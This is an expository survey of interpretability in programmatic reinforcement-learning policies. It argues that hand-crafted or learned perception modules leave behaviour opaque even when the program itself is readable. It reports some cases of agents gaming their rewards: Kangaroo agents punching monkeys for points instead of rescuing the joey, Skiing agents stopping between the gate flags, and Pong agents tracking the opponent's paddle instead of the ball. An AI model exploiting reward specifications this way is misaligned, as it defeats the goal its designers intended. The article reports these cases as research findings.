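# Residual opacity from hand-crafted features and neural perception in programmatic policies

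## Programs, features and perception in a learned policy

A programmatic policy chooses actions using a short program, a decision tree, a set of logical rules or a formula that a person can read. Researchers build such policies to replace neural networks in tasks such as playing video games, controlling simulated robots or scheduling factory machines. The program's inputs are usually features, which are named quantities such as the height of a ball on the screen, rather than camera images or screen pixels. A separate perception module supplies these features. Residual opacity is the part of the whole system's behaviour that a reader cannot learn from the program alone, and how much there is depends largely on the perception module.

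### Reinforcement learning and its policies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) describe it as a loop in which an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and usually a number called the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from observations. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Pong, an early table-tennis video game often used in this literature, the observation is the screen image, the actions move a paddle up or down, and the reward is a point won or lost.

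A neural policy uses a neural network to map pixels to a score for each action, through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the weights. Anyone with the weights can compute what the network will do on a given screen, but it has no line of code that corresponds to "move towards the ball", and it is hard to establish anything about its behaviour across all screens.

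Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing the policy in a small programming language. A person can read such a policy, symbolic tools can check it against a stated property, and the language's restrictions rule out many unwanted policies early in the search. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose decision trees mainly to allow such checks, which they considered very inefficient or infeasible for deep networks. Each inner node of a decision tree compares a feature with a threshold to select a branch, and the leaf at the end gives the action.

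Another motive for using programmatic policies is that they can be repaired. A network may score well by exploiting a coincidence in its training environment, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues point out in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a picture of which inputs mattered does not show how the network used them. If the policy is a program, an expert can find the faulty line and change it. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) gives a similar reason, that people find neural policies hard to understand, verify and debug.

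Many of these programs come from distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a neural one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Train a neural policy, the expert, by reinforcement learning.
2. Let the expert act, and record each state it visits together with the action it takes there.
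3. Fit a tree or other simple model to these pairs, as in ordinary supervised learning.
4. Let the simple model act. It makes mistakes and so reaches states that the expert never visited. Record the expert's action for those states too, add them to the data, and fit again.

After several rounds, one keeps the best model. Bastani and colleagues added a weight of V(s) − min_a Q(s, a) for each state s, where V(s) is the return the expert expects from s and Q(s, a) is the return after taking action a there first. The weight is large where a wrong action can greatly reduce the return, so the tree uses its limited number of branches on those states.

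Programmatic policies can also be learned without distillation. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search over program structures directly and tune the numbers in each one, without imitating an expert. In other systems, a language model writes the policy. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), for example, the model writes Python programs that play Atari games and revises them based on records of play.

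### The split between perception and program

Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients*, state the structure of such systems most plainly. They divide a policy into a network that turns raw observations into symbols and a program that turns symbols into actions. Write x for the raw observation, f for the perception module, z = f(x) for the features and P for the program. The action is then

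a = P(f(x)).

A Pong rule might move the paddle up if the ball is above it and down otherwise. Here x is the screen image and z is a pair of numbers, ball.y and paddle.y. Screen coordinates usually count from the top, so a higher ball has a smaller y, and P is the test ball.y < paddle.y. With the ball at 60 and the paddle at 90, the paddle moves up.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) prints fragments of a Pong controller that a language model wrote. An early version steers the paddle towards ball.y and holds still within 8 pixels of it. A later version steers towards ball.y + 5 × ball.dy, which is roughly where the ball will be five time steps later. Neither version contains code for finding the ball. Other software supplies ball.y and computes the velocity, ball.dy, by comparing consecutive frames.

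A module could supply ball.y by copying it from the game's memory, by averaging the positions of pixels of the ball's colour, or by running a large neural network with an output that somebody has named ball.y. The text of P is identical in all three cases. Let U be the set of feature values for which P outputs "up". We can read U from the program, since it contains every pair in which ball.y is less than paddle.y. The paddle goes up on the screens {x : f(x) ∈ U}, and that set changes with f while U stays the same. We can therefore learn from P alone only which action follows from given feature values.

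The boundary between f and P is partly a matter of convention. For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues have the language model write short formulas that compute features from joint angles and speeds, and a numerical search then fits the weights that turn those features into motor commands. The formulas could count as part of either f or P, and the choice makes little difference because they are readable. Opaque parts can also come after the program. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) use readable rules to select a skill, such as surfacing for air in a submarine game, and a neural network then carries it out. They claim only that the rules show why the agent selected a skill, since the network's choice of individual moves stays opaque.

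### Kinds of perception module

Perception modules differ in how much of them is trained. A module that only supplies sensor readings has no trained part. The car-racing programs of Verma and colleagues read quantities such as engine speed, so f is just the instrument and any scaling of its output. Engineers often add hand-written calculations. In Hu and colleagues' work on factory scheduling, a separate small program computes each feature from the raw state of the factory. Their "available machine ratio", for example, is 0.5 when five of ten machines are free. This kind of f is also code, so a reader can inspect it with enough effort.

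In simulators and games, unlike in the physical world, the computer that draws the scene already stores where everything is. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that decodes the memory of Atari games into an object-centric state, a list of the objects on the screen with properties such as class, position and size. Again f involves no training, though people had to work out which bytes hold which quantity. Ahmed and colleagues take their Pong features from this software, and both papers by Kohler and colleagues use it for their Atari programs.

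A robot with a camera has no such memory to read, so f has to start from images, which in practice requires a neural network. The direct method is to train the network on labels. People mark the ball in many images, or note for each image whether some statement about it is true, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Concept bottlenecks, which force all information through a layer of human-named quantities, usually get their names this way. The perception network in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) produces the kind of output a program typically receives from a learned detector. For each named statement, it estimates from a raw image the probability that the statement is true. It is trained separately from the policy. People choose the names and examples for a labelled detector, but they don't write the computation that leads from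 pixels to a name.

Labelling images takes work, and some detectors avoid it by relying on regularities in the images. Glanois and colleagues describe a method that divides video frames into blobs of pixels, tracks the blobs over time, and treats blobs that move alike as one object. Such a method can locate an object but cannot identify it as, say, a ball, so a person has to name the objects afterwards. The method may also divide the scene into objects that have no ordinary name.

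Reward can also shape the detector. Penkov and Ramamoorthy fix the program in advance and train only the network in front of it. For each observation x_t the network gives a probability distribution f_θ(z | x_t) over possible feature values, where θ stands for its weights. The system draws one value z_t, the program turns it into an action, and the game goes on. The program has no weights to train, so it drops out of the gradient for a whole episode, which is simply

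Σ_t ∇_θ log f_θ(z_t | x_t).

Training multiplies each term by how much better the return was than expected, so feature values that led to good results become more probable. The method works for any program that finishes in finite time. But training shapes z only through the reward the program earns when it runs on z, and no term compares ball.y with the position of the ball.

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, regard this as a serious weakness. They train the meaning of relations such as "left of", and write that training on reward alone frequently gives poor or uninterpretable meanings. They therefore add a second training term that pulls each relation towards a generic definition from a language model. Too strong a pull prevents the relation from adapting to the game, but if the pull is too weak, the relation may change so much that its name no longer describes it. Their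 system also shows that one perception module can mix several of these kinds, since the trained relations take their inputs from a list of objects that another component extracts.

### What "interpretable" can mean here

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" is a name for several distinct ideas. Applied to a system of the form P(f(x)), the question "is it interpretable?" runs together at least four:

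- Can a person follow the program?
- Do its inputs have clear meanings?
- Are the values of those inputs correct?
- What in the raw observation do those values depend on?

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The form of the model does not guarantee this, since a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also separates the effort of reading the whole model from the effort of working out one decision, because a single decision uses only one path through a tree. In their 2025 paper, Kohler and colleagues measure both by rewriting every policy as plain sequential Python, then recording its size in bytes and the time it takes per decision. Emunds and colleagues instead count the rules and average the number of conditions checked per decision.

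Lipton's notion of decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation, which he says disqualifies some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". Kohler and colleagues print one policy for a small driving task, in which a car must climb out of a valley, that starts by computing 0.969 × s[0] − 30.830 × s[1] + 0.575. The arithmetic is simple, but readers can't interpret it unless they know that s[0] is the car's position and s[1] its velocity. Even ordinary words can be unclear. Shindo and colleagues note that "left of the ladder" in the game Kangaroo has to mean to the left and on the same platform, while "left of the diver" in the submarine game Seaquest applies at any depth.

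A feature with a clear meaning can still have the wrong value. Suppose the ball is at 60 and the paddle at 90, but f returns 95 for the ball. The program correctly follows its rule and moves the paddle down, away from the ball. To find the fault, someone has to compare f(x) with the ball's true height. Delfosse and colleagues give this as a reason for using explicit object lists, since without them one cannot tell whether an agent played badly because it missed an object, confused two objects or reasoned wrongly.

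A detector can output correct values while relying on the wrong parts of the image. For example, a detector might compute ball.y partly from the height of the opponent's paddle, which stays close to the ball's height in ordinary play, and still be accurate on every frame of a test set. Detecting this dependence requires checking whether ball.y changes between two frames, x and x′, that differ only in the opponent's paddle. Ordinary play may never produce such a pair, so a high accuracy score does not rule out the dependence.

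Published work on programmatic policies usually addresses only whether a person can follow the program. Kohler and colleagues report in 2025 that researchers disagree about how to define interpretability but agree that it should relate to "how humans understand policy actions given states". The phrase "given states" takes z for granted. Their 2024 paper argues that a transparent policy is not necessarily interpretable, but mainly because some transparent policies have too many rules. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes a function from states to logical statements and builds its rules on top of it. Emunds and colleagues also assume accurate object extraction, although they add a test with noisy detections, and they state that their complexity measures cover only the symbolic layer.

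Bastani and colleagues use a Pong tree that works from symbolic features, not pixels. They call this restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a model of how the world changes and engineers have to write that model in symbolic terms anyway. This justifies checking P on its own features, but it gives no assurance about f. When the same tree gets its features from a detector running on camera images, a proof about ball.y holds for the real ball only as far as the detector is right.

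## Hand-designed features as program inputs

The perception module is easiest to inspect when people write all of it by hand. Even then, the code alone doesn't give a reader enough information. The car-racing programs from 2018 by Verma and colleagues are an example. Besides printing the code, Verma and colleagues ran it with faulty sensors and proved some facts about its output.

### A racing program with two inputs

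The programs by Verma and colleagues drive a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The full simulator offers up to 89 sensor readings, and the driver controls acceleration, brake, clutch, gear and steering. The programs run in a simpler practice mode with 29 readings and control only acceleration and steering. An automatic search finds each program by imitating a trained neural driver, but it considers only programs that fit a template supplied by the researchers. The template allows standard feedback controllers and conditions for switching between them. Without it, the search found no program that could finish a lap. People therefore designed the program's general shape as well as its inputs.

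The acceleration program in the paper reads two of the 29 sensors, TrackPos and RPM. In plainer notation, and without repeating the formula for each branch, it is:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - RPM)
             + 0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

The condition tests whether the car is in the middle of the track. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), which uses the same simulator, explains that TrackPos is 0 in the middle and that the car is off the track beyond 1 or −1. The condition therefore holds only within a thousandth of the distance from the middle to the edge. On a track ten metres wide, that is a strip one centimetre across. Someone who didn't know the scale might think 0.44 is the normal target and 0.40 is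 for a car that has strayed, when the car should almost always be using 0.40. The branch also makes little difference on the easier of the two training tracks, where programs without any conditions lapped in 61.60 seconds and programs with them in 61.56.

The next lines set a target for engine speed, and the formula pushes RPM towards it. If the target is 0.40 and RPM has been 0.36 for five readings, the 3.97 term gives 0.159, the sum adds 0.002 and the last term is zero, so the program accelerates gently. If RPM has instead just risen to 0.36 after four readings of 0.35, the last term becomes −0.488 and the total is about −0.33, so the program eases off even though the engine is still below its target. Anyone can do this arithmetic, and to that extent the program is as readable as its designers say.

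Verma and colleagues assume that RPM takes values between 0 and 1, whereas *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), the manual for a competition that uses TORCS, defines the sensor in revolutions per minute and gives it no upper limit. Some code between the simulator and the program must therefore rescale the reading. If that code divides by 10,000, a target of 0.40 means 4,000 revolutions per minute, but the program doesn't contain the divisor. The target also doesn't determine the car's speed, because that depends on the gear, which the program neither reads nor sets.

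The neural driver was faster than the programs on both training tracks, with laps of 54.27 seconds against 61.56 on the easier one. But it crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the programs finished all four. Verma and colleagues took this as evidence that programs transfer better. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) proposes instead that the programs cope with sharper turns because they drive more slowly. The code is at least compatible with this explanation, since it holds the engine near a fixed speed regardless of the road ahead.

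### Blocked sensors and proved bounds

To test robustness, Verma and colleagues made some sensors defective during a race. Each defective sensor had a fixed probability of returning no reading, and otherwise returned the correct one. They chose RPM and TrackPos for the main test because they knew from the code that the programs depend on them. The table gives the distance each driver covered before crashing.

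| Track | Chance of blocking | Neural driver | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The programs did far better. Their readable code also helped in choosing the test, because it shows that the acceleration formula does not use the other 27 readings. But a reading can also be wrong rather than missing. If the engine-speed sensor read 10% low, the program would aim for a true value of about 0.444 instead of 0.40, and its code would look the same.

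Verma and colleagues also used symbolic tools to prove two kinds of statement about the programs, one of which is a bound on the actions. If RPM stays between 0 and 1 and TrackPos between −1 and 1, acceleration lies between −54.53 and 53.03, and steering between −101.08 and 101.08. Calculating the extremes of the acceleration formula by hand gives about −51.2 and 50.5, nearly all from the 48.79 term. Verma and colleagues concede that their bounds are not very useful in TORCS, which clips every action to a fixed range, and offer them as a demonstration for other environments.

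The other statement, about smoothness, is that if the changes between the last six RPM readings add up to less than 0.006, acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. In the formula, the 48.79 term can contribute at most 0.29 to this change and the 3.97 term at most 0.02. Another 0.16 arises if the car enters or leaves the central strip, because the target then jumps. These add up to about 0.48. A similar proof bounds the change in steering when TrackPos changes slowly.

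These guarantees about P all rest on assumptions about feature values. The assumption that RPM lies between 0 and 1 depends on the rescaling code. The assumption about TrackPos fails when the car leaves the track, so the steering bound doesn't apply there. Verma and colleagues wrote that they "only considered environments with symbolic inputs", and they named perceptual inputs as a natural next step.

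### The state behind a verified Pong tree

Bastani and colleagues extracted their Pong features from the screen image. They describe the state as seven-dimensional but list eight quantities: the ball's two coordinates and two velocities, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the player's paddle. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and computing it takes four successive positions. Their distillation algorithm, VIPER, produced a 769-node decision tree that takes this state as input and won 21–0, the maximum score.

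They verified this tree's robustness, which is a narrower property than winning. Robustness here is the largest ε such that the action stays the same when every number in the state changes by no more than ε. They computed it at five randomly chosen states, in under three seconds each, and found values from 0.5 to 2.8. For a neural policy at the same five states, a standard verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. At a state where ε is 0.5, an error of more than half a unit in the extracted ball position could change the action.

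Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree never loses at Atari Pong, because they had no model of how the game evolves. They proved it for a toy version instead, in which a wall replaces the opponent, the state has five numbers, and the tree has 31 nodes. The checker first found a counterexample in which the paddle oscillated and could miss a ball near the edge of the screen. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed this and allowed the proof to succeed, as did lengthening the paddle slightly. This is a good example of what readable policies make possible, but the five numbers describe the toy game completely, and no perception module is involved.

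### Lipton's argument and a reply

Few people have an intuition for a feature like the jerk of a paddle. From cases like this, Lipton argues that a linear model is not always more interpretable than a neural network. To perform as well as the network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, and a person may then follow every step of the arithmetic without knowing what the numbers stand for. The network's calculation is hard to follow, but its inputs are usually raw or lightly processed, so they at least mean something to a person.

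*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, adopts the same condition on inputs. Under its definitions, a person can simulate a model only if each input is readily interpretable, and "cumbersome features" do not meet this condition.

But a program cannot simply go back to raw inputs, because a complex state representation limits how readable its branches can be (Dang-Nhu, 2020, *PLANS*). If the state is an 80 by 80 pixel image, a condition might compare one pixel's brightness with a threshold, and nobody could say what the branch is for, since pixels mean something to a person only in combination. Dang-Nhu therefore restricts conditions to high-level statements, such as that an enemy is present. Program designers need features of some kind, but it remains to be seen whether those features have to be obscure.

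A natural reply to Lipton is that an engineered feature can itself be a readable formula. The scheduling programs of Hu and colleagues are the best case for it. Their framework, ProRL, chooses among five standard rules for deciding which job a factory should process next. Its conditions use five concepts from earlier scheduling research. Two are ratios: the share of machines that are available (AM) and the share of operations that are available (AO). The other three are called balances: of load across machines (LD), of remaining time across jobs (JD) and of the shortest remaining operation times (ST). The appendix prints the formula for each one. One learned policy begins with this condition:

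1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the condition holds, the policy picks the job with the most work remaining. If all five concepts equal 0.5, the left side is 0.235 and the condition holds. If ST rises to 0.9, the left side drops to about −0.5, so the program moves on to its next condition and selects the job with the fewest operations remaining.

The formulas matter here because the names mislead. If J_i is the processing time that job i still needs, then

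JD = (max J_i − min J_i) / max J_i.

JD is 0 when every job needs the same amount of time and approaches 1 as the jobs become more unequal. A high "balance" value therefore indicates poor balance. The formulas for LD and ST have the same form. Hu and colleagues correctly interpret ST as variability among operation times, but a factory operator who has only the program and the list of names could easily get three of the five concepts backwards.

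Hu and colleagues also had a language model explain the policy, and they suggest checking that such an explanation uses only concepts in the program and gives each coefficient the correct sign. An explanation could pass this check and still give the operator the mistaken idea that poorly balanced operation times favour the most-work rule. Someone would have to read the formula for ST to catch the error.

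The reply to Lipton therefore works if the reader has the formulas and reads them, though how far it extends depends on the formula. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) distinguishes readable features from understandable ones. The logarithm of humidity is readable, since a reader can tell from the words exactly what it is. An understandable feature must refer to something in the real world that users can reason about, which generally excludes the results of mathematical operations unless they are familiar concepts. The available machine ratio is both readable and understandable, while the jerk of a paddle is readable but, for most people, hardly understandable. Hand-written features are therefore opaque only to readers who lack the expertise or don't make the effort to work through f as well as P.

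### Moving complexity into a feature

A small Pong example shows how much of that effort can move between f and P. Let b be the height of the ball and p the height of the paddle, each a whole number from 1 to n. The policy should move the paddle up exactly when b > p. If the policy is the usual axis-aligned decision tree, in which each node compares one feature with a threshold, it needs at least 2n − 1 leaves.

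The proof uses the fact that each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a rectangle of pairs (b, p) and gives a single answer for the whole rectangle. Consider the n pairs (i, i), where the answer is "no", and the n − 1 pairs (i + 1, i), where it is "yes". No leaf can contain two of these pairs:

- A "no" pair and a "yes" pair need different answers.
- If a leaf contains (i, i) and (j, j) with i < j, its rectangle also contains (j, i), where the answer is "yes".
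- If a leaf contains (i + 1, i) and (j + 1, j) with i < j, its rectangle also contains (i + 1, j). There b is at most p, so the answer is "no".

The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 2n − 1 pairs, and that many is enough. It can test whether b ≤ 1 (if so, "no"), then p ≤ 1 (if so, "yes"), then b ≤ 2, and so on up to n − 1. These tests produce 2(n − 1) leaves, and the last remaining pair, (n, n), adds one more.

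An Atari screen is 210 pixels high, so n = 210 and the tree has 419 leaves. If the designer supplies the difference d = b − p as a feature, the tree tests only whether d > 0 and has two leaves. The two trees always choose the same action. The size a program needs to be can therefore depend on whether the designer supplies relations between objects or only their coordinates.

The bound applies only to a tree that makes the comparison exactly, and playing well may not require that. The VIPER tree has 769 nodes, of which 385 are leaves. That is too few leaves to compare two heights exactly on a scale of 210 values, but the tree still won every point.

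In this example the feature is a single subtraction, and the two-leaf policy is easier to understand. But, as with ball.y, the tree would look the same however d was computed. In the extreme case, a feature could hold the action that a neural policy recommends, and the program could be one line that returns it. A reader could fully understand that program without learning why the system acts as it does.

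### What measures of interpretability count

Researchers usually measure the size of the program. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves, and its pruning cuts one pole-balancing policy from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. By that measure, adding d to the Pong features would improve a policy by reducing it from 419 leaves to 2.

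The byte counts and timings that Kohler and colleagues introduced in 2025 are more careful, since they put trees, formulas and small networks into the same plain Python before comparing them. However, these measures start from the state s that the environment returns and leave out the work of producing it. For Atari games, s comes from software that extracts objects, and it has 20 numbers in Pong, 180 in Seaquest and 452 in Breakout. Neither the size of that software's code nor its running time is counted. For example, their study includes oblique trees, whose nodes can test a weighted sum of features such as b − p. The subtraction counts towards the policy's size and time if the tree does it, but not if the environment supplies the difference.

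This choice is reasonable because Kohler and colleagues compare kinds of policy on the same task with the same inputs, so f would add the same amount to every score and would not alter the ranking. The scores become misleading when the policies being compared use different features, and elaborate features may even improve a policy's score. When Kohler and colleagues fitted a model to predict the time per decision from properties of the task, the number of features accounted for 81% of the predictive importance. A designer who packs the same information into fewer features should therefore tend to get a better score.

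The same problem with measuring complexity arises for a program's outputs. Emunds and colleagues compare their rules for Seaquest with an earlier set that chose individual moves. The earlier policy had 16 rules and checked an average of 23.56 conditions per decision. Theirs has two to four rules and checks at most three conditions, which they describe as well within the limits of human working memory. Much of the reduction comes from having neural networks choose the individual moves, as they note in the table that reports it.

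Tests with people could in principle catch what these counts miss. In *ReShap* (2026), participants get the policy and selected states from Atari games, and have to work out which action the agent would take. This tests more directly whether people can follow a program, but it still leaves out f. If participants get the state as numbers, someone has already computed the features for them, and if they get a picture of the screen, they use their own eyes instead of the agent's perception module.

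For many programmatic policies, nobody has run even this kind of test. In *DiPRL*, the source of the scheduling programs, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) train programs by gradient descent while pushing them towards a single definite structure. They write that it is important to verify whether the programs improve interpretability, and they leave studies with people to future work. They also warn that users may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, and that a short program can behave badly when the states it receives are biased.

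Their own example shows how much a short program can leave unsaid. It balances a pole on a cart by pushing left if

−0.16 − 0.31·f0 − 2.1·f1 − 6.6·f2 − 2.3·f3 > 0

and right otherwise. A caption explains that f2 is the angle of the pole. If f2 is 0.1 and the other features are zero, the sum is −0.82 and the cart moves right. This helps only if a positive angle means that the pole leans to the right. With the opposite convention the same line of code would knock the pole over.

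### What the designer left out

A reader who has the formula for every feature can solve the problems of names, units and signs. Features the designer never supplied are harder to deal with, because they appear in neither the program nor the formulas.

The VIPER state for Pong contains nothing about the opponent's paddle, so the tree can't react to the opponent, although the neural expert it imitates plays from the full screen. A reader can see that the tree doesn't use the opponent's position, but can't tell whether the algorithm had that feature available and left it out because it didn't help, or never had it. The omission did no visible harm to the score.

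In TORCS the search had 29 readings and used two for acceleration, so anyone who knows the list can see that it did not use the other 27. The practice mode had already removed many more. The competition manual describes 19 range finders that measure the distance to the track edge ahead, and another 36 sensors that cover the full circle around the car, which cannot all fit in a set of 29 readings. Without those 36, a driver may have no way to notice a car coming up from behind, which is dangerous in a race but harmless when it practises alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports that its designers "carefully select a subset" of 18 types of sensor after experiments. The policy contains no record of those experiments, though they may have been thorough.

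Omitted features can also change the meaning of those that remain. In Lipton's example of a linear model relating flu risk to vaccination, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so without those features vaccination can appear to raise the risk. In another of Lipton's examples, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needed treatment would have put them in danger. Both models are easy to read, but the reader needs outside knowledge to see what is wrong.

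Leaving out a feature means that f gives the same output for observations that differ in a way that matters. If f(x) = f(x′), then P(f(x)) = P(f(x′)) for every program P, so no edit to the program can make the system treat x and x′ differently. A reader of P can learn that it treats all observations with the same z alike, but needs f and a list of the raw inputs that f ignores to find out which situations in the world those are.

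## Object descriptions taken from the simulator

For the racing and scheduling programs, people chose each feature the program could use. An object-centric state requires fewer such choices because it describes every object in a scene by the same few properties, and training then determines which of them matter. OCAtari reads these objects from an Atari game's memory, so the features are almost always correct and no part of the perception module f is learned. Researchers can therefore use these games to study what still goes wrong when perception works and the program is readable.

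### Reading objects from a game's memory

OCAtari records each object's class, position, size and colour, and for some objects also an orientation or a value such as the level of an oxygen bar. Delfosse and colleagues use "object" only for small things the player can interact with, so they count walls and mazes as background.

The Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory. To find out what the bytes mean, the developers first wrote an extractor that looks for known colours in expected places on the screen. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. The extractor tracked the objects while people and software agents played, and the developers looked for bytes whose values correlated with each object's position. They could also change a byte and see what happened on the screen.

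Once the right byte is found, its value often still has to be decoded. River Raid stores some positions as a point in a grid plus an offset, and Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category. OCAtari therefore contains hand-written decoding rules for each game, which also check, for example, whether an object has been destroyed. In the notation here, x is the memory content instead of the screen image, and f is ordinary code. This code runs about 50 times faster than the screen-based extractor, which matters when training takes millions of frames.

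Delfosse and colleagues tested the memory method by comparing it with the screen-based one, counting an object as correct if the two positions were within 5 pixels. They report F1 scores, which penalise both missed objects and false detections. The average over seven games was 93.9%, while two systems that learn to find objects without labels scored 77.3% and 31.5%. The 93.9% measures agreement between two hand-written methods, and some disagreements are not errors. The memory method keeps listing ghosts that blink and objects hidden behind others, which the screen-based method can't detect. A policy that uses the memory method may therefore be given positions that a human player would not know.

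The memory also lacks some information, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so OCAtari can list the ghosts but not the walls. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an agent could learn the maze, since the walls don't move. But a decision tree could only encode that knowledge as thresholds on the player's position, and a reader would need a map of the maze to understand their purpose.

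### From objects to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built policies on top of OCAtari that they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. The name refers to two successive concept bottlenecks, one of objects and one of relations. They build an agent in four stages:

1. **Objects.** OCAtari supplies the list of objects, with each one's class, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
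2. **Relations.** A fixed set of hand-written functions computes further quantities from this list, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed.
3. **A small network.** Reinforcement learning trains a network with two layers of 64 units to choose actions from these quantities.
4. **A tree.** VIPER, the distillation algorithm described earlier, turns the network into a decision tree.

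The first two stages together form f, and the tree is P. The network is used only during training, so a person can read everything between the memory and the action in the finished agent.

People can also guide the agent by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions they consider irrelevant, and by writing extra rewards in terms of the relations. On most of the nine games in the study, SCoBots scored about as well as or better than neural networks trained from pixels for the same 20 million frames. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the unguided SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the pixel networks 16.4.

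The extra rewards mattered most in Kangaroo and Skiing. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but agents scored more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. A reward for moving towards the joey led them to complete the level. In Skiing, the first extra reward depended on the agent's position relative to the two flags of a gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers added a reward for speed. Named features made both rewards easy to write, but someone still had to watch the agent to discover that the first Skiing reward was wrong.

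To find out how much the relations contribute, Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents without them. The small networks did noticeably worse on only one game, Seaquest, but the trees did worse on six of the nine. A network can compute the difference between two coordinates internally, but an ordinary tree can only approximate it with many thresholds, as the leaf count for Pong in the previous section shows. The trees are therefore readable and competitive partly because people wrote the useful comparisons into f.

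### The shortcut in Pong

The best-known result from SCoBots came from reading the tree for Pong. Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path to an action in one state and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This suggested that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

Such a strategy can work because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 99.6%, and two rank correlations were 99.5% and 96.4%. An agent can therefore replace the test `ball.y < paddle.y` with `enemy.y < paddle.y` and almost always get the same result. The two tests disagree only when the agent's own paddle is at a height between the ball and the opponent.

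Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that the opponent's paddle is a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This is plausible for networks that play from pixels, but less convincing for the trees, since OCAtari's memory method can track objects that blink.

To check their reading of the tree, the researchers tested agents trained on ordinary Pong on a version in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and the pixel networks fell to about the level of random play. The opponent must have disappeared from the trees' object list as well as from the screen, because a tree that still received its position would have played as before.

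The pixel networks' dependence on the opponent had been hard to see. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that an output is estimated to depend on, had highlighted the ball and both paddles. This pattern is consistent with a sensible strategy of meeting the ball and aiming it past the opponent, but equally with using the opponent to position the network's own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the results call into question both the faithfulness and the level of detail of such maps. The lack of detail is enough to explain why the dependence was missed, since the maps marked the opponent's paddle but couldn't show how the network used it.

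Emunds and colleagues later printed a complete SCoBots tree for Pong, which is more informative than a single path but harder to read. Of its 31 tests, 13 use the ball's height and only five use the opponent's position, so counting features would not show that the agent depends on the opponent. Five tests subtract a vertical position from a horizontal one or the reverse, as in ball.x − enemy.y, which has no obvious meaning in the game. Four other tests have no effect because both branches lead to the same action. One test compares the ball's height with −1.96, so code outside the tree must rescale the screen coordinates. The actions are called LEFT and RIGHT, although the paddle moves only up and down.

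The strongest evidence for the shortcut is therefore the path combined with the test with the invisible opponent. A reader can see from the path that the tree compares the paddles, but needs to know how the opponent moves to understand why this wins games. How the opponent moves is part of the game, and is in neither P nor f. If the opponent behaved differently, the same correct features and readable tree would produce a losing player.

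### Removing the opponent from the inputs

Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects, so the agent had to learn without it. The resulting trees averaged 17.5 points on ordinary Pong, slightly more than before, and could also play the version with the invisible opponent. Evidently an agent doesn't need to see its opponent to win, since it can rely on steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

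OCAtari computes each object's position separately, giving the features z = (z_ball, z_player, z_enemy). Overwriting the bytes that store the opponent's position therefore changes z_enemy but leaves z_ball and z_player the same for that frame. The opponent's current position can reach the tree only through z_enemy, so removing z_enemy hides that position from the tree. The opponent can still influence later actions by hitting the ball, but that is part of the game. A learned detector may not separate the objects this way.

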